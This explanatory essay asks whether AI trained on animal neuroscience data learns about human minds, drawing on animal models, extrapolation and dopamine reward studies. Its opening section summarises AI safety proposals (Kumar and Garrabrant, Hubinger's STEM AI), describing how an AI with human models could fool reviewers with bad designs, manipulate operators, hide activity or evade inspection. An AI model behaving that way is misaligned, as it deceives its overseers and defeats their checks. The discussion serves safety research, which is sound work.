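# Whether animal neuroscience and behavior data give knowledge of human minds

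## Why would anyone train an AI on animal data but not on human data?

Neuroscientists learned most of what they know about how brain cells work together from animals. A neurobiologist writes in The Transmitter's *Thanks to new technologies, neuroscientists have more direct access to the human brain* that the advances of the past 80 years came almost entirely from rodents, fish, flies, monkeys and other laboratory species. In the European Union and Norway in 2023, mice made up about 75% of the animals used in brain research, rats 13%, zebrafish 11%, and monkeys and other primates less than 0.05%. These figures come from the European Brain Council's *The Role of Animal Research in Advancing Brain Health & Research*, a page that argues for continued animal research.

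Recordings of single human brain cells are hard to get. Scanners that work through the skull are too coarse and slow to follow a single cell, so researchers have to bring an instrument right up to living brain tissue. In people, they have long depended on patients who were already having brain surgery for epilepsy or other conditions, as The Transmitter explains. Anyone training an AI on brain cell activity will therefore mostly use animal data, whatever they think about safety.

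Someone might train an AI on animal data but deliberately leave out human data because, according to some AI safety research, an AI that has learned little about people may be less able to manipulate them.

### The proposal to leave people out

Large language models learn a great deal about people from human writing. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) asked safety researchers to put more work into advanced AI that works without human models, which are any representations inside an AI that let it predict or explain what people think, want or do. One example is an accurate predictor of whether people will approve of a plan.

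Kumar and Garrabrant's main illustration is a system that designs a transit network for a new city. Engineers test it on invented cities, and people review the results. If the system has no model of human judgment, a design that looks good probably is good, because the system could aim for the reviewers' approval only by solving the problem. A system with an excellent model of the reviewers could also win approval with a bad design that looks good, and if that is easier to produce, the reviewers should expect to be fooled. P(good | looks good) is therefore lower for the system with the human model. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies old tests instead of the material, because the higher the score, the less it indicates about what the student knows. They grant that leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem entirely. Engineers who keep rejecting designs that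 look wrong and adjusting the system will slowly select for designs that fool them, but Kumar and Garrabrant expect that pressure to be much weaker.

A more direct argument is that a good psychological model of people, including the mistakes they make and what they overlook, would help an AI that wanted to hide its activity, get around a security system or talk an operator into something. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," Kumar and Garrabrant write, meaning that a modest error in building a system that models people could produce one that manipulates them. Modelling people could also make oversight harder, because an inspector looking inside a system would probably find it easier to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people than to tell honest thoughts about people from scheming ones.

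Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. If a programming mistake makes a system pursue some goal without limit, a goal about abstract puzzles seems safer than one about human wants, where a flipped sign could make the system pursue exactly what people hate. Two smaller concerns are that a detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer, and that predicting goal-directed creatures might produce goal-directed parts inside the AI. They think the second effect is small, and they don't present their overall case as decisive. But they think developers have to choose early in a project whether to model humans, because modeling them badly is worse than modeling them well or not at all.

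In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) turned the idea into a design called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools, which examine what happens inside a model, to make sure it wasn't thinking about anything else. The hope is again that such a model would be far less able to trick anyone than one with complex models of human behavior.

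Hubinger is fairly cautious about STEM AI. A system confined to science could still build another system that models people. The restriction also rules out much of what people want AI for, though protein folding or nanotechnology alone might be worth a great deal. And a STEM AI could not help make other AI systems safe, since its own safety depends on not modeling humans. Hubinger mentions a partial remedy, which is to use it for whole-brain emulation, or copying a brain in software. That is neuroscience, but it would produce something like a human mind, so the boundary of "science without people" was already unclear in 2020.

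Developers can already remove harmful knowledge from training data to make AI safer, according to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. This seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to build weapons, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text. The datasets are so large that it is hard to make sure every harmful item is gone. Another approach is to leave the knowledge in and train the system to have no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Ghosn and colleagues, 2026) argues that a suitably trained system can predict agents and their actions without such goals. If that is right, keeping an AI ignorant of people matters less.

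### Why neuroscience is an awkward case

Animal neuroscience is hard to place between subjects that have almost nothing to do with people, such as theorem proving, and subjects that are mostly about people, such as advertising. The brain cells may come from a mouse, but researchers usually study them to learn about humans.

Funders openly treat animal research as a way to understand the human brain. The NIH BRAIN Initiative (2023), a large research program of the US National Institutes of Health, aims to revolutionize that understanding. In a later roadmap, the NIH BRAIN Initiative (2025) planned to use findings about brain circuits in animals to study people, and vice versa. The European Brain Council defends animal studies because animals share genes, molecules and brain anatomy with humans, and because at least one in three Europeans lives with a neurological or mental condition. Monkeys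 are a valuable model of human cognition because their brains resemble ours, according to The Transmitter's *The neuroscience questions that need nonhuman primates* (2026). However, in September 2026 the NIH announced its biggest push so far to move medical research beyond animal models and toward human-based methods, which it expects to be more predictive.

To the extent that animal research does what its funders hope, an AI trained on it will learn something about people. If the research fails, the AI won't be much use for treating them. The safety proposal calls for a useful neuroscience AI that can't manipulate anyone. That is possible only if "knowing human minds" covers several different things, and animal data can teach an AI what it needs for treating people without teaching it what it needs for manipulating them.

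### Four ways to know a mind

It does, and a small example is enough to pull them apart. A woman at dinner keeps checking her phone.

With a month of timestamps, her phone company might be able to predict her next glance reasonably well without knowing why she looks.

Knowing the *mechanisms* means knowing which cells respond to the buzz, how the brain compares the message she hoped for with the one she got, and how the result becomes a movement of her hand. A scientist could know all of this about brains in general and still not know when she will next look at her phone.

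Another kind of knowledge is knowing *what changes behavior*, such as whether she would check her phone less if it delivered her messages once an hour, and whether she would check it more if they came at random. The phone company's log may not show this, since it covers only the settings she actually had.

*Learned content* is what a particular person or culture has acquired, including language, norms, beliefs, reputations and a life history. Perhaps her sister is in surgery tonight, or perhaps her boss expects a reply within ten minutes and she thinks a colleague lost his job for being slow. The hand moves the same way in both cases, but anyone who wanted to comfort or deceive her would need to know which it was.

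Some of the four kinds of knowledge raise more concern about manipulation than others. Kumar and Garrabrant's list of what a manipulative system could use includes how people would respond to different behavior from the system, which is knowledge of what changes behavior. That knowledge is much more dangerous when combined with learned content. A fake message from the hospital works on a woman who is waiting for news from one, and on hardly anyone else. Mechanisms look less useful to a manipulator, although knowing how brains respond to unpredictable rewards might help someone design a phone app that is hard to put down. It's at least conceivable that mouse data could teach an AI a good deal about mechanisms, and something about what changes behavior, while containing none of the learned content that the fake message depends on.

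### How researchers train animals and record their brains

Much of this research rests on two kinds of learning. In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that a neutral signal predicts something good or bad. Pavlov's dogs heard a sound before they got food, and after a while they salivated at the sound. They got the food whatever they did. In reward-based conditioning, also called instrumental or operant conditioning, the reward depends on what the animal does. A rat that gets a pellet for pressing a lever presses it again. The phone plausibly involves both. The buzz comes before a message, so the buzz becomes exciting, and picking up the phone is sometimes rewarding, so she does it more.

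*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a good example of the reward-based kind. Twelve laboratories trained 139 mice on the same task. A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to bring it to the center by turning a small wheel with its front paws. The mouse got water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a two-second wait for a wrong one. The mice got about 81% of trials right. The experimenters also made the pattern four times as likely to appear on one side as the other for a stretch of trials, then switched the odds without warning. On some trials they showed no pattern, and the mice still chose the rewarded side 58.7% of the time, clearly better than chance, because they had learned the odds.

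While the mice worked, the researchers recorded the activity of their brain cells. A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse, called a spike. A Neuropixels probe is a thin needle with hundreds of recording sites along its length, each of which picks up spikes from nearby neurons. Software then sorts the spikes by shape and location, on the assumption that similar spikes come from the same cell. Some of the resulting "units" still mix several neurons together. Meshulam and colleagues obtained 621,733 units from 699 probe insertions, and only 75,708 passed their tests for a cleanly separated single cell.

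Calcium imaging is the main alternative. Researchers give neurons a substance that glows when calcium flows in, as it does when a neuron fires, and film the flashes through a microscope. The largest such dataset that also maps the connections between the neurons covers about 75,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex, according to the review *Dissecting neuronal circuit function and dysfunction in Alzheimer’s disease mouse models* (2026).

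### Three kinds of animal data

"Animal data" can mean quite different things, and the wheel experiment produced all of them.

Strictly speaking, non-human data means raw recordings, behavior and measurements taken from animals other than humans, such as spike times, wheel angles, licks, and video of the paws and whiskers.

The task design and the labels also come from people. Experimenters decided that a mouse should turn a wheel for water, and they labeled one moment in the recording as the "choice" and another as the "reward".

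Papers on animals also contain a good deal of information about humans. Meshulam and colleagues, for example, describe their mice in English, for human readers, in terms of decisions and expectations. The design of the tasks also contains some human information.

The same division would apply to the woman at dinner. A raw record of her evening would list buzzes and hand movements. Someone might label some of the movements "checked phone". An article about compulsive phone use would be different from both, and an AI could learn far more about people from it than from the list.

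### How an AI learns from these data

Developers usually train a large model in two stages. In pretraining, an automatic procedure runs the model on a large, general dataset and adjusts its internal numbers each time it makes an error. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the pretrained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Fine-tuning can work with little data because the model has already learned the general patterns.

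*BrainWideBench* (Andre, Mahato and colleagues, 2026) turned the wheel experiment into a standard test of this approach. Models are pretrained on 126 of the mice and then tested on 13 others. For the tests of behavior, the first 40% of each new mouse's trials are available for fine-tuning, the next 20% for checking progress, and the last 40% for the final test. The model must infer from brain activity alone how fast the wheel is turning, how much the mouse is licking, which side it chose and whether it got its water, among other things. Pretrained models did better than models trained on a single session, but how much better depended heavily on how well the pretraining task matched the final one. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025) found a similar benefit in the mouse visual cortex, where a model with a shared, pretrained core needed little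 data from a new mouse and did better than models whose cores were trained on that mouse alone.

A rule against human data would have to cover both pretraining and fine-tuning. A model pretrained on data from thousands of mice would no longer be animal-only if a developer then fine-tuned it on a few hours of recordings from a surgical patient. The rule would also have to specify which animal data it allows. Some of the models that Andre and colleagues tested are pretrained to predict the activity of neurons hidden from them, which requires no labels for the mouse's choices or rewards. Others also learn from those labels. A language model trained on neuroscience papers is a different case, even if every paper is about mice, because people wrote the papers.

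## What justifies carrying a finding from an animal to a person?

The mice in the wheel experiment learned which side of the screen the pattern appeared on more often, and they kept choosing that side when the screen was blank. An AI trained on recordings from these mice might learn how a mouse brain does this. To conclude that people do it the same way, we have to assume that people share the mechanism with mice, that it does the same job in both, and that no additional mechanism overrides it in people.

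Any of these can be false. All mammals need to get rid of phenol, a toxic compound, but different species use different chemistry. *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, by the philosophers LaFollette and Shanks (1995), reports that humans process about 80% of it by attaching sulphate, while pigs process about 95% of it by attaching glucuronic acid. A chemist who inferred the human mechanism from pigs would get it wrong.

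Two species can share a part that does something different in each. *Salpingoeca rosetta*, a single-celled relative of animals, has no neurons, but it has a gene for a protein that matters at synapses, the junctions between neurons. *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms* (Athéa and Heck, 2026) reports that in *S. rosetta* the protein is in the cell nucleus and has an unrelated function.

Other differences between species can override a shared mechanism, a problem philosophers call masking. The drug TGN1412 activates immune cells through a receptor whose outer part is identical in humans and in the monkeys that researchers tested, and the monkeys tolerated it. Six volunteers then took one five-hundredth of the dose that had been harmless in monkeys, and their immune systems went out of control. The likely reason, according to *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, is that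 humans carry the receptor on an additional type of immune cell and the monkeys don't. The prediction was badly wrong even though everything the researchers knew about the shared mechanism was correct.

Overrides can also be social. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) describes a nutrition program in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that cut severe malnutrition among children under two by at least a third, and a copy of it in Bangladesh that achieved little. The children's biology was presumably much the same, but in Bangladesh men did the shopping, mothers-in-law often ran the household, and food meant for mothers and young children often went to other relatives. If social differences like these can stop a finding from carrying over from one group of people to another, they can certainly stop one from carrying over from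 mice to people. For example, someone doing the wheel task might ignore the recent odds because the instructions said the odds were about to switch.

### Homology and analogy

Biologists distinguish two kinds of similarity between species. Homology is similarity inherited from a common ancestor. A bat's wing and a human hand are homologous, even though they have different functions. Analogy is similarity of function that need not come from common ancestry, as with a bat's wing and a fly's wing.

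Two organs can be homologous in one respect and analogous in another. Bird wings and bat wings are homologous as forelimbs, because their common ancestor had forelimbs, but analogous as wings, because that ancestor couldn't fly. So a claim that part of a rat's brain is homologous to part of a human brain is incomplete until someone says in what respect. The two species may have inherited the same type of cell, or the same connection between two regions, but now use it differently.

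Homology is a reason to expect a shared mechanism, while analogy is a reason to expect only a shared function. LaFollette and Shanks think researchers often confuse the two, and they name two mistakes. The functional fallacy is to infer a shared mechanism from a shared function. Bird and mammal lungs both supply the blood with oxygen, but bird lungs move air in one direction through a set of air sacs, while mammal lungs pump it in and out with a diaphragm. The phylogenetic fallacy is to infer a shared mechanism from close kinship. Rats and mice are close relatives, but tests of whether a chemical causes cancer gave the same result in both for only 70% of the chemicals tested, and for 51% when the comparison was for cancer at a particular site in the body.

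(One of their examples has not aged well. They say that humans are closer relatives of pigs than of rats, so that the phenol result runs against kinship. Genetic family trees now put rodents closer to us than pigs, so the phenol result is about what kinship would predict.)

Genetic similarity does not guarantee that a finding in an animal will hold in people. Chimpanzees share about 99% of our protein-coding DNA, but those that researchers infected with HIV in the 1980s and 1990s did not develop the symptoms of AIDS, as Green describes in *Animal Models of Human Disease*. Biologists later saw AIDS-like illness in wild chimpanzees with related viruses, so the contrast with humans is less clear than it first seemed.

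Kinship is still evidence if researchers use it carefully. When a trait appears in many related species, their common ancestor probably had it, so researchers can infer that another descendant, such as humans, probably has it too. This reasoning works because evolution modifies existing traits in small steps, and every intermediate version has to keep the animal alive, which limits how much two descendants can differ. The inference works best for the components of a mechanism and is much weaker for what a whole person will do, because it can't rule out masking.

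LaFollette and Shanks think animal research is a poor way to test hypotheses about people. Their position still leaves it a large role, because they think it is an excellent source of such hypotheses.

### Face, construct and predictive validity

This problem is hardest in psychiatry, because a rat can't report whether it feels hopeless. In 1984 the psychologist Paul Willner proposed three standards for animal models of depression, and researchers still use them for mental disorders generally. A model has face validity if it resembles the human disorder, construct validity if it shares the disorder's causes, and predictive validity if it predicts which treatments work in people.

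Willner's own definitions, set out by Van den Berg (2022) in *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder*, were stricter than the short versions. For predictive validity, a model of depression should respond to all effective antidepressants, across several chemical types, and to no ineffective drugs, and the drugs' relative strength in the model should match their relative strength in patients. Face validity requires symptoms that are specific to depression and that occur together in some group of patients. Construct validity requires that researchers can interpret both the animal's behavior and the human symptom unambiguously, that the two are homologous, and that the symptom has an established connection to depression.

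Learned helplessness, an animal model of depression, is a good test case. Experimenters gave dogs shocks that they couldn't escape. Later, when escape was possible, those dogs passively accepted the shocks, while dogs that had been able to escape from the start did not. Willner rated the model's predictive validity highly because various antidepressants reversed the passivity, while the drugs tested that don't treat depression did not. Its face validity was more doubtful. The animals had many symptoms that resembled depression, but helplessness also occurs in other disorders, and it wasn't clear which group of depressed patients the animals resembled.

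Separation experiments show how much construct validity depends on knowing about people. Infant monkeys taken from their mothers first screeched and cried, then went quiet, much like the young children in hospital whom the psychoanalyst John Bowlby had described. The cause was probably the same in both. But more experiments on monkeys could not have settled two questions on which psychiatrists disagreed: how that childhood state relates to depression in adults, and whether losing a loved one is even a major cause of adult depression.

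Willner reviewed 18 animal models in *The validity of animal models of depression* (1984). Five could be judged only on prediction, seven on prediction and appearance, and six potentially on all three standards. In *Model organisms in neuropharmacology 2024*, Rivi, Sik and colleagues (2026) still conclude that no single model fully meets all three, and they recommend combining species. Researchers also have not agreed on which standards a model has to meet. *Logical fallacies in animal model research* describes a later proposal with nine.

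The usual rodent tests for depression are also somewhat circular. Athéa and Heck point out that these tests involve behavior that people don't show, and that researchers accept them mainly because existing antidepressants change the behavior. Researchers using such tests might find more drugs like the existing ones but tend to miss new kinds. All three standards also compare the animal with something researchers know about humans, whether a symptom, a cause or a response to treatment.

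### The extrapolator's circle

An animal is a trustworthy guide to people only if its mechanisms resemble ours in the ways that matter. To find out whether they do, a researcher has to study the mechanisms in people. LaFollette and Shanks argue that a researcher who has done that already knows most of what the animal study was meant to show. The philosopher Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*.

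The lack of a known reason against carrying a finding from an animal to a person is not enough to justify doing so. Trott explains why in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book. Someone who knows almost nothing about two species will also know of almost no differences between them, so this rule would allow people to extrapolate more confidently when they know less.

Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the animal, then compare it with the human one only at the stages where the two species are likely to differ in a way that affects the result. Often they can concentrate on a late stage, because an early difference doesn't matter if it can affect the outcome only by changing that late stage and the late stage looks the same in both species.

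His main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by molds. It causes cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People who are exposed to it get more cancer, but that is only a correlation, and nobody could ethically run the experiment that would settle whether people respond more like rats or mice.

The body processes aflatoxin in two phases. Researchers found that the first phase is similar in mice, rats and humans, but that in the second, mice are far better at making the poison harmless. In rats, the processed poison also attached to DNA in liver cells and produced a characteristic mutation, which researchers also saw in human cells in a dish. On this evidence, rats are a better model for humans than mice are. Trott reasonably objects that one part of the comparison used living rats but human cells in a dish, which might explain some of the difference in DNA damage.

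Howick and colleagues deny that Steel has escaped the problem. His comparisons of the first and second phases both used human studies, which they argue make the rat studies redundant. They also question whether anyone can be sure of having found the stage that every causal path must pass through. For example, doctors once gave certain heart patients drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, reasonably expecting that fewer extra beats would mean fewer sudden deaths. In a trial of 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those on two of the drugs died of cardiac arrest or disturbed heart rhythm, compared with 1.2% of those on a placebo. The drugs had activated another mechanism that nobody suspected.

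The charge of redundancy seems overstated. The human studies showed how human tissue handles aflatoxin, but it was the rat studies that showed aflatoxin causes cancer in a living body. The human data were also far safer to collect than the experiment they replaced. The worry about missed mechanisms is harder to answer, and Steel's method can only reduce it. But both sides agree that every comparison between an animal and a person includes some data from a person.

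### A reasoner with no human data

Comparative process tracing can't start without some human data. An AI that had seen only animal recordings could work out the mouse's mechanism in great detail but would have nothing to compare it with.

It could still reason from kinship if it were given one easily obtained fact about humans, their place on the family tree. It could also look for results that hold across many species. Each species has its own misleading quirks, so if rabbits, monkeys and several others all give the same result, a quirk of any one of them is unlikely to explain it.

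Inferring from agreement across species has worked in medicine. In 1913 an experimenter showed that feeding cholesterol to rabbits damages their arteries, and others later got the same result in several more species, though not in rats or dogs. As more species showed the effect, researchers could reasonably argue that cholesterol would do the same in people, even though they didn't yet understand the disease well enough to compare mechanisms.

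Exceptions can be as useful as agreement between species. The first statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, had almost no effect in rats, and the company nearly gave up on it. The biochemist Akira Endo and his collaborators then found that the rat liver compensates by making more of the enzyme the drug blocks. That suggested the drug would work in species whose livers don't do this, and it did in dogs and monkeys. An AI with data from many species could learn a lot from cases like this about which findings tend not to hold in other species.

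Testing more species could not rule out an override that exists only in people, such as the effect of reading the instructions. It might have exposed the danger of TGN1412, if one of the species happened to have the receptor on the relevant cells.

However, the circle concerns whether a conclusion is justified, and an unjustified conclusion can still be true. If people follow the odds as mice do, a model trained on mice will predict people fairly well, whether or not anyone has grounds for expecting it to. Anyone hoping that an AI trained only on animal data will be ignorant of people faces the same circle, because they can't show that what it learned fails to transfer to people without testing it on human data.

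### How alike are the brains?

Neuroscientists have made many of the comparisons that Steel's method calls for, at least at the level of cells. They usually extract the nuclei of individual brain cells, measure which genes are active in each, and use software to group the nuclei by similarity. If a group from one species matches a group from another, researchers treat the two as the same inherited type of cell.

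The most relevant comparison for reward and decision-making is of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions and form habits. Johansen, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-species consensus atlas of the primate basal ganglia*, analyzed 1.8 million cell nuclei from humans, macaques and marmosets and found 61 cell types that all three species share. They found nearly all of the same types in existing mouse data, despite roughly 80 million years of separate evolution. A few had no clear match in the mouse, in some cases perhaps because the earlier studies had sampled too few cells.

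Within most cell types, gene activity in one primate correlated with activity in another at above 0.8, but every type also had thousands of genes whose activity differed at least twofold between some pair of the primates. One of these genes, OPRM1, carries the instructions for the main receptor for morphine. Its activity marks out particular patches of the striatum, the largest part of the basal ganglia, in rodents but not in primates. A drug that acts on that receptor may therefore reach a different mix of cells in a person than in a mouse, even though both have the same cell types.

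The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, looks similar in this respect. *Comparative cellular analysis of motor cortex in human, marmoset and mouse* covers more than 450,000 cell nuclei from the region that controls movement. The three species have broadly the same cell types, and the more closely related species are more alike. But few of the genes that identify a type in one species also identify it in the others, and the proportions of the types also differ.

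The arrangement of the cells has changed more visibly. According to *Human neocortical expansion involves glutamatergic neuron diversification*, neurons in the upper layers of the cortex are about six times as densely packed in the mouse as in the human temporal lobe. Deep in the third layer, human neurons vary in size about four times as much as mouse neurons. *Conservation and divergence of cortical cell organization in human and mouse* (Fang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) mapped the activity of 4,000 genes in slices of human temporal cortex. Human and mouse cells sat in similar layers but had different neighbors, and contacts between neurons and other kinds of brain cell were much more prominent in people.

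Some of the differences between mice and humans probably arose in the mouse's lineage. Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2026), in *Comparative transcriptomics reveals differences in cortical cell type organization*, compared the visual cortex of mice with that of opossums, whose ancestors split from ours and the mouse's early in mammalian history. The mouse had its own specializations, including a sharper distinction between certain neurons of the upper and deeper layers. So the mouse isn't a basic mammal to which evolution added human features. Neuroscientists mostly didn't choose the mouse for its resemblance to us. *Repurposing model organisms in neuroscience* (2025) argues that they often adopt a species from another field because the tools and track record already exist, which leaves many studies with a weak basis for extrapolation.

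Matching whole regions is harder than matching cells. The best-known dispute is over the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead associated with planning and self-control. In primates, much of it has a distinct layer of small, tightly packed cells that the rodent frontal cortex lacks. Some anatomists conclude that rodents have a counterpart only of the parts without that layer. Others still call the rodent area prefrontal because its connections and the effects of damaging it are similar. The two sides are partly asking different questions, one about ancestry and the other about function. But the answer affects how well many rodent studies of decision-making apply to people, because they record from this area.

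So the evidence of shared parts in the basal ganglia is very good. The evidence that those parts do the same job is much weaker, since a list of active genes doesn't show what a circuit contributes to behavior. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the translational gap in systems neuroscience*, argue that a circuit which controls some behavior in a mouse may belong to a quite different network in a person, where the regions that connect it to the rest of the brain have expanded enormously. This is plausible, but it is more a warning than a measured result. All the human comparisons above used human tissue, so an AI restricted to animal data could not have learned from any of them.

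### How many people is an animal result worth?

For many purposes, it's more useful to ask how much evidence an animal finding provides about people than whether it carries over. A short calculation gives the answer as an equivalent number of human subjects.

Take the wheel task again. On trials with no pattern, the mice chose the favored side 58.7% of the time, or 0.587. Suppose a researcher wants to know the average for people and hasn't tested any. The mouse figure can serve as a prior, which is a starting estimate with a stated uncertainty. Let *t* be the typical gap between the averages of different species, and let *s* be the typical spread between individual people. (Both are standard deviations, and the values below are invented.)

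If the researcher relies on the mice alone, the variance of the estimate is *t*². If the researcher instead tests *n* people and takes their average, the variance is *s*²/*n*. The two are equally informative when

*n* = *s*²/*t*²

If *s* = 0.2 and *t* = 0.1, then *s*²/*t*² is 0.04/0.01 = 4, so all the mouse research is as informative as data from 4 people. If *t* = 0.02, the ratio is 0.04/0.0004 = 100, so the mouse research is as informative as data from 100 people.

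These figures assume that the researcher knows the mouse average exactly. With a finite number of mice, the uncertainty in that average has to be added to *t*². If individual mice also vary by 0.2, the 139 mice in the experiment are worth 3.9 people when *t* is 0.1, and about 58 when *t* is 0.02. A million mice would raise those numbers to 4 and 100, which are the limits because adding mice does not shrink the gap between the species.

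Suppose the researcher then tests ten people, who average 0.75. The best estimate averages their results with the prior of 0.587, counting the prior as some number of extra people. If it counts as 4 people, the estimate is (4 × 0.587 + 10 × 0.75)/14, or about 0.70. If it counts as 100, the estimate is about 0.60, which is close to the prior.

That is fine if *t* really is 0.02, but an overconfident prior can easily be worse than no prior. If the researcher only assumed 0.02 and the true value is 0.1, the mouse data outweigh much better evidence from people. Even after 100 people had averaged 0.75, the estimate would still be only 0.67.

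The inference therefore depends on *t*. We can estimate it directly by comparing many quantities that researchers have measured in both mice and people to see how far apart they usually are. The gap is probably small for how a common type of neuron fires and large for how much someone trusts a stranger, so a value of *t* estimated from one kind of measurement may be badly wrong for another.

An AI with no human data would have to rely on the differences between animal species, and assume that humans differ from those species by about as much as the species differ from each other. LaFollette and Shanks criticized much the same assumption in cancer testing, where policy was based on the assumption that rats match humans as well as they match mice. The method is also very imprecise. If the averages for three species have a standard deviation of 0.1, the usual 95% range for the true standard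 deviation is about 0.05 to 0.63. The resulting prior could be as informative as data from 15 people, or only a tenth as informative as data from one person. Even that range assumes that the three species count as independent evidence, which mice and rats hardly do. Testing a modest number of people on several tasks that mice have already done would narrow the range considerably.

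## Do findings about reward in rats and monkeys hold for people?

Reward learning is one of the few areas where researchers have made much the same measurements in monkeys, rodents and people. The central idea is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. An animal should change its expectations only when a reward is better or worse than it expected.

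### How the prediction error works

Suppose a monkey sees a light and a second later gets a drop of juice, which we can count as a reward of 1. At each step, the error is

error = *r* + *gV*(next) − *V*(now)

Here *r* is the reward the monkey just received, *V*(now) is the value it expected, and *V*(next) is the value it expects from here on. The discount *g*, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each error, the monkey adds a fraction of that error to *V*(now), which moves the expectation toward what happened. For simplicity, the fraction is one half and *g* is 1.

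At first the light means nothing to the monkey, so its value is 0. When the juice arrives, the monkey expects nothing further, and the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Adding half of that error to the light's value raises it to 0.5.

On the second trial, the light is already good news. The monkey couldn't have known when it would appear, so it was expecting 0 just beforehand, and the error at the light is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The juice is now only half a surprise, with an error of 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the light's value rises to 0.75. Over several trials the error moves from the juice to the light:

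| Trial | Value of the light | Error at the light | Error when juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 5 (no juice) | 0.94 | 0.94 | −0.94 |

On the fifth trial the experimenter withholds the juice. The error is 0 + 0 − 0.94 = −0.94, and the light's value drops to 0.47.

The term *gV*(next) lets one signal gain value from another. Suppose the light has reached a value of 1, and a tone now comes before it. If *g* is 0.9, the error when the light first follows the tone is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The tone gains value from this error before any juice arrives. Computer scientists call this method temporal-difference learning and use it to train machines.

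### What dopamine neurons do in monkeys

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that certain neurons in the monkey midbrain, which release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning and movement, fire in almost exactly this pattern. The review *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* describes how these neurons fired more when juice came unexpectedly. Once a visual signal reliably preceded the juice, they responded to the signal instead of the juice. When the expected juice didn't come, they fired less than usual.

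The match extends to the amount and timing of the reward. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, the response grows with the gap between the reward and the expectation. If the juice comes late, the neurons stop firing at the expected time and fire when it arrives. Negative errors are harder to measure, because a neuron can't fire less than zero times a second. The commentary *What is to be Done?* points out that these neurons can't simply be signaling pleasure, since an expected drop of juice would then excite them as much as an unexpected one.

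### Recordings from the human midbrain

Dopamine neurons are deep in the brain, and the best opportunity to record from them in people is during surgery for Parkinson's disease. Surgeons implant an electrode to stimulate a deep brain region, often while the patient is awake. Zaghloul and colleagues (2009), in *Human Substantia Nigra Neurons Encode Unexpected Financial Rewards*, recorded from 10 such patients during a card game. One deck paid off 65% of the time and the other 35%. The patients made about 90 draws in five minutes. They chose the better deck about half the time at first and 70% of the time by the end.

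The researchers found 15 probable dopamine cells in the substantia nigra, a midbrain area with many dopamine neurons. They counted a win as unexpected if the patient's earlier results with that deck, especially the recent ones, made a win less likely than not. Fourteen of the 15 cells fired more after unexpected wins than after unexpected losses. Firing showed no clear difference between expected wins and expected losses.

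The basic finding seems to hold in people, though the evidence is weaker than in monkeys. Larger positive errors went with somewhat more firing, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.09). The effect came mainly from extra firing after wins, so there is less evidence that firing dips after disappointments. The cells also didn't respond when the decks appeared, but the same two decks appeared after every draw, so seeing them gave little new information. A more serious problem is that the researchers identified the dopamine cells partly by how they responded to feedback, using criteria from earlier studies. This may have favored cells that behaved like the ones in monkeys.

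The patients' reward was a picture of gold coins and the ring of a cash register, not real money. The picture and sound mean something only to a person who has learned about money. Learning from errors seems to work the same way whatever is being learned, and in these patients it drew on knowledge of money, which the monkeys in the juice experiments didn't have.

### Dopamine release and social exchange

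Recordings of firing give only part of the evidence, because dopamine neurons affect other cells through the dopamine they release. Kishida and colleagues, in *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations in human striatum encode superposed error signals* (2016), measured dopamine in 17 Parkinson's patients as they placed bets and won or lost money. The measurements came from the striatum, which receives much of the dopamine that the midbrain neurons release.

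Dopamine there followed a mixture of the ordinary prediction error and a counterfactual error, which depends on how much better or worse the outcome could have been. The animal work had led the researchers to expect that it would follow the ordinary error alone. Someone who bets a little and wins has done better than expected, but would have done better still with a larger bet. In the mixture, that missed gain counts against the win.

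Kishida and colleagues suggest that dopamine neurons may normally behave this way in a situation that animal researchers hadn't tested, or that the result may come from a type of dopamine neuron nobody has identified yet. If the first explanation is right, people may be no different from monkeys, and the theory was incomplete for both. This would be an unusual failure to transfer, because the human experiment would have corrected the animal science.

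Batten, Bang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine and serotonin in human substantia nigra track social context*, used the method to study social behavior. Their four patients, each tested in two operations, played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $20 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. A program made all the offers, but the patients believed that half came from people and half from a computer. The two sets of offers were the same. The patients accepted 75% of the offers they thought came from a computer but only 50% of those they thought came from people.

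The rapid changes in dopamine fitted the animal theory fairly well. Dopamine rose when an offer was better than the previous one and fell when it was worse, whoever had made it. Serotonin, another signaling chemical, followed the size of the current offer. But the overall level of dopamine was higher when patients thought they were playing against people, which a simple prediction error for money doesn't explain. Some of that difference might have arisen because each human opponent had a new face and name, while the computer looked the same every time. Four patients is also a very small sample, even with 60 offers in each operation.

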